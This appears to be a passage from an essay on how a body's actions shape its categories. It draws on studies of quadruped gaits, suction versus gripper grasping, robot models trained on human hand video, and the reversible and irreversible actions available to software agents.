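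The gait can change what the ground affords as well as how it feels. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) tested 11 gaits on seven terrains and measured how often a foot that should have been on the ground was touching it. On most terrains the figure was 95% to 100%. As gaps grew wider, walking, ambling, trotting, pacing and pronking (jumping with all four feet at once) lost more footholds, while bounding and galloping lost almost none.

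The gaits that often failed probably did so because they need a front foot and a hind foot on the ground at the same moment, which requires ground in two places about a body length apart. When a robot bounds, its two front feet land side by side and the hind feet follow. A trotting robot would therefore have to sort terrain by whether it offers two footholds at that spacing. A person walking upright doesn't need this category, though someone crawling over a cattle grid would. The study measured contact between feet and ground, so it shows that the distinction matters for the body, but not that the controller represents it.

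### When two bodies share an affordance

Renaudo, Zech and colleagues (2022), in *Computational Models of Affordance for Robotics*, give the example of a coffee mug, which a person can drink from, a mouse can hide behind and a fly can land on. Comparing such cases requires a rule for when two affordances are the same. Renaudo and colleagues cite a definition that Erol Sahin and others proposed for robots in 2007, in which an affordance links a group of equivalent effects to a group of pairs, each consisting of a thing and a behaviour that together produce one of those effects.

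If "the object ends up higher" is a single effect, then lifting a mug by its handle and lifting it with a gripper round its rim belong to the same affordance, even though the movements differ. Some neurons in monkeys' brains show this kind of grouping. They respond when the animal grasps something with its hand, and respond in the same way when it grasps with reversed pincers, which close as the hand opens and so require the opposite motor commands.

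Different bodies can require different properties of an object to produce the same effect. A gripper that opens to 8 cm can pick up a sponge, but it can't get its fingers round a large glazed tile lying flat on a table. A suction cup 4 cm across can pick up the tile. If the pump lowers the pressure inside the cup by half an atmosphere, the outside air presses the tile against it with about 64 newtons, which is enough to hold 6 kg. The sponge falls off the cup because it leaks air.

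A person can pick up both the tile and the sponge by hand, so for a person they belong in the same category. A suction cup can lift only objects whose surface holds a vacuum, which puts the tile with a window pane and the sponge with a wire basket. This grouping is a strong candidate for a body-foreign category because people don't ordinarily handle objects in a way that distinguishes them by this property. It is an imperfect example, since a person can put the sponge to their lips and suck air through it.

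Systems with very different sensorimotor contingencies can also share a category, on Hoffmann and Pfeifer's view. They point out that a robot with no thirst, and few sensors in its skin, must have a much poorer experience of a glass than a person does. If it can still recognise a glass, fill it and hand it to someone, they think it makes sense to credit the robot with the concept. How far the robot's categories agree with a person's would depend on how many uses the two bodies have in common.

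### Human hands as one more robot

A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction in words and outputs movements for a robot. Engineers usually train it on recordings of robots that people steer by remote control. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) asked whether such a model could also learn from recordings of people using their own hands, if the training treated people as another kind of robot.

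Researchers recorded 14 hours of people doing household tasks while wearing cameras on their heads and wrists. Software tracked 17 points on each hand and converted them into the position and angle of an imaginary robot hand. The researchers then trained π0.5, a model already trained on data from many robots, on an equal mix of these recordings and robot recordings of similar tasks. Each test involved a home, a set of objects or a rule that appeared only in the human recordings.

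| Test | Extra training on robot data only | Robot and human data |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new kitchen | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing new objects from a table | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour into two cartons | 57% | 78% |

The egg task is especially informative about categories because an egg's colour makes no difference to what a gripper can do with it. When trained only on robot data, the robot placed the eggs more or less at random. The distinction came entirely from people, and the robot learned it when its training included video of their hands.

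Kareer and colleagues repeated the tests with models that had seen less varied robot data beforehand. Adding the human recordings didn't help models that had seen none or a quarter of the full variety of scenes and tasks. The benefit grew with more variety and was larger still when the earlier data included other kinds of robot. They also plotted the models' internal representations with t-SNE, which places similar items near each other on a flat map. In the models with little earlier training, human and robot recordings formed separate clusters, which began to overlap as the variety increased.

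The overlap is good evidence that the better models stopped separating the recordings by body. It is weaker evidence about why the human data helped, because the overlap and the benefit both grew with earlier training, and one may not have caused the other. Previous studies with less data had found that human recordings could improve a robot's performance even when the human and robot representations stayed separate. The plots also come from the part of the model that handles pictures and words, while a separate small network turns that part's output into continuous movements.

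The engineers had also removed much of the difference between the bodies beforehand. They described human movements in nearly the same terms as the robot's, and asked people to repeat each task in separate episodes and keep their hands in view. They did not try to translate the opening and closing of the gripper, because it is hard to tell from video how far a hand is open while it holds something, so the model learned gripper control from robots alone. The representations therefore merged for tasks that both bodies could do, in a format that suited both, and the comparison left out the part of the action where a gripper is least like a hand.

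In one test, however, clearing the table, human data alone produced a score of 25%, compared with 65% for data from the robot that would do the job. Data from a different robot arm helped about as much as human data, so the gap had more to do with the mismatch between bodies than with the data being human. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, likewise treats adapting a shared model to a particular body as a separate problem.

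### Commands, queries and edits

A software agent acts by running commands, sending queries and editing files. Its effectors have no size or weight, so what it can do depends on properties other than leg length or shoulder width. The predictions below follow from the definitions of action-relative categories, not from measurements of such agents.

Consider an agent that can run commands on a company's computers and send email, but has no camera or printer.

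| Thing | Can the agent reach it? | Can it copy it? | Can it undo a change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project file with a saved history | yes | yes | yes |
| Customer database with no backup | yes | yes | only if it made a copy first |
| Email it has already sent | yes | yes | no |
| Signed contract on the desk beside the computer | no | no | no |

For this agent, distance depends on access, not physical location. It can reach a file on a server on another continent as easily as one in the next folder, but it cannot reach the sheet of paper next to the keyboard. Similarity between objects likewise depends on what happens when the agent changes them. A three-line note and an archive of a million pages are alike in this respect if both have a saved history, since changes to either can be undone. If one of two identical text files controls a live website, the files differ because editing that one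 can change the site.

An agent can copy a program, an action with no close equivalent for a hand. It can then run one copy until it crashes, delete half of another and leave the original alone, whereas someone who drills into a door to find out what it is made of damages the door. Copying does not necessarily create new distinctions, because the formal definition of a situation already covers every sequence of actions an agent might try. But it lets one agent carry out tests that would exclude each other on a single original, and so discover distinctions that an agent without copies would have to guess.

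It is debatable whether any of these categories are foreign to the human body. Programmers also sort changes by whether they can undo them, and they had words for these categories long before software agents existed. They type the same commands as agents, so if typing counts as a bodily action, most of an agent's categories are familiar. Scale might produce less familiar ones. An agent that can run a thousand copies of a test at once could reasonably group problems by whether they split into independent parts, where a person working alone would see no difference.

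An agent's behaviour is a poor guide to whether it categorises actions by their effects. An agent that asks permission before deleting a file may have been instructed to, or may have been trained on many warnings about deletion. An experimenter could test for such categories by building a system in which "delete" stores a file safely and "archive" destroys it. After the agent had used both commands for a while, the experimenter could check whether its internal representations grouped "archive" with other irreversible actions. If the grouping still followed the usual meanings, it probably came from human text.

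One study has looked at whether a model groups pictures by command, though in a video game. In *Sensorimotor Affordances in a Global Latent Workspace*, Kuske and VanRullen (2025) used rewards to train an agent to get through a tower of rooms and obstacles, and recorded 850,000 pairs of a picture and the command the agent chose. They then trained a second network on these pairs to link pictures and commands through a shared set of 32 numbers. Pictures clustered in this shared space by whether the agent had moved forward or back, slid left or right, or jumped. The clusters for turning were less distinct. A network trained only to reconstruct the same pictures showed much less of this structure.

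The second network could also run in reverse. When Kuske and VanRullen fed in a forward movement, it produced scenes with open space ahead, and when they fed in a backward movement, it produced scenes with walls. Given a picture, it produced the agent's actual command 74% of the time.

Kuske and VanRullen call these matches affordances, but an affordance is any action available to the agent, and they measured only the actions it took. In a corridor with the exit at one end, the agent can walk both ways but nearly always walks toward the exit, so the network would learn to associate the corridor with that direction. The clustering is also less surprising than it may seem, because the network was trained to match pictures with commands. The network never acted and learned only from a log of another system's play, so the study does not show how that system grouped the rooms.

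### What pushes categories apart and what holds them together

A new effector makes new differences matter, as the formal results about adding actions imply. Human influence tends to limit this effect, because people choose the tasks, provide many of the demonstrations, and built most of the places and objects. Renaudo and colleagues note that chairs can look very different, but their designers all meant them to support a sitting person. A robot learning its way around a kitchen is therefore surrounded by objects that already fall into categories based on human use.

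Robot arms like the ones in Kareer and colleagues' study are subject to all three of these influences. People operate them by remote control, in homes, on jobs such as tidying and sorting. Because their grippers can also do few useful things that a hand can't, one would expect their categories to be close to human ones, except where the gripper is worse than a hand. The human influence was probably even stronger on the language models that Jones and colleagues questioned, since those models had only descriptions of the robots' bodies.

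Legged robots are less tied to human movement and human-made surroundings, since no person can demonstrate a gallop on four legs and natural ground was not made for anyone. But engineers took the names and patterns of many of these gaits from animals, so the robot's footholds may often resemble a horse's. Drones move even less like people, but much of their work takes place around buildings and on routes that people choose.

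The robots that explore by pushing and grasping learn from the effects of their own actions, with no human demonstrations of the task, so in principle their bodies have the most influence on the categories they form. But the experimenters chose the objects and programmed the pushes, and a robot with a few human-like actions and a table of household objects has few opportunities to form categories that humans would find strange.

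Software agents' actions are the least like those of a hand, but people also strongly influence these agents. The models that drive them learned from human text, and people wrote the commands and their manuals and set the tasks. Before it has ever sent an email, an agent could know from its training text that a sent email can't be recalled. Even if a researcher finds a category such as "actions that can't be undone" inside the model, it is therefore difficult to attribute that category to the agent's own actions.

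The two influences need not cancel out, because human tasks determine which outcomes count as success, while the effector determines which differences between situations affect whether the robot succeeds. Suppose a warehouse robot uses suction cups to sort parcels by postcode. The postcodes are a human grouping, but within each postcode the robot also has to distinguish parcels with smooth, airtight wrapping from those in netting or loose cloth. The best place to look for body-foreign categories in a working robot is probably among the distinctions it has to make to finish a job that people gave it.
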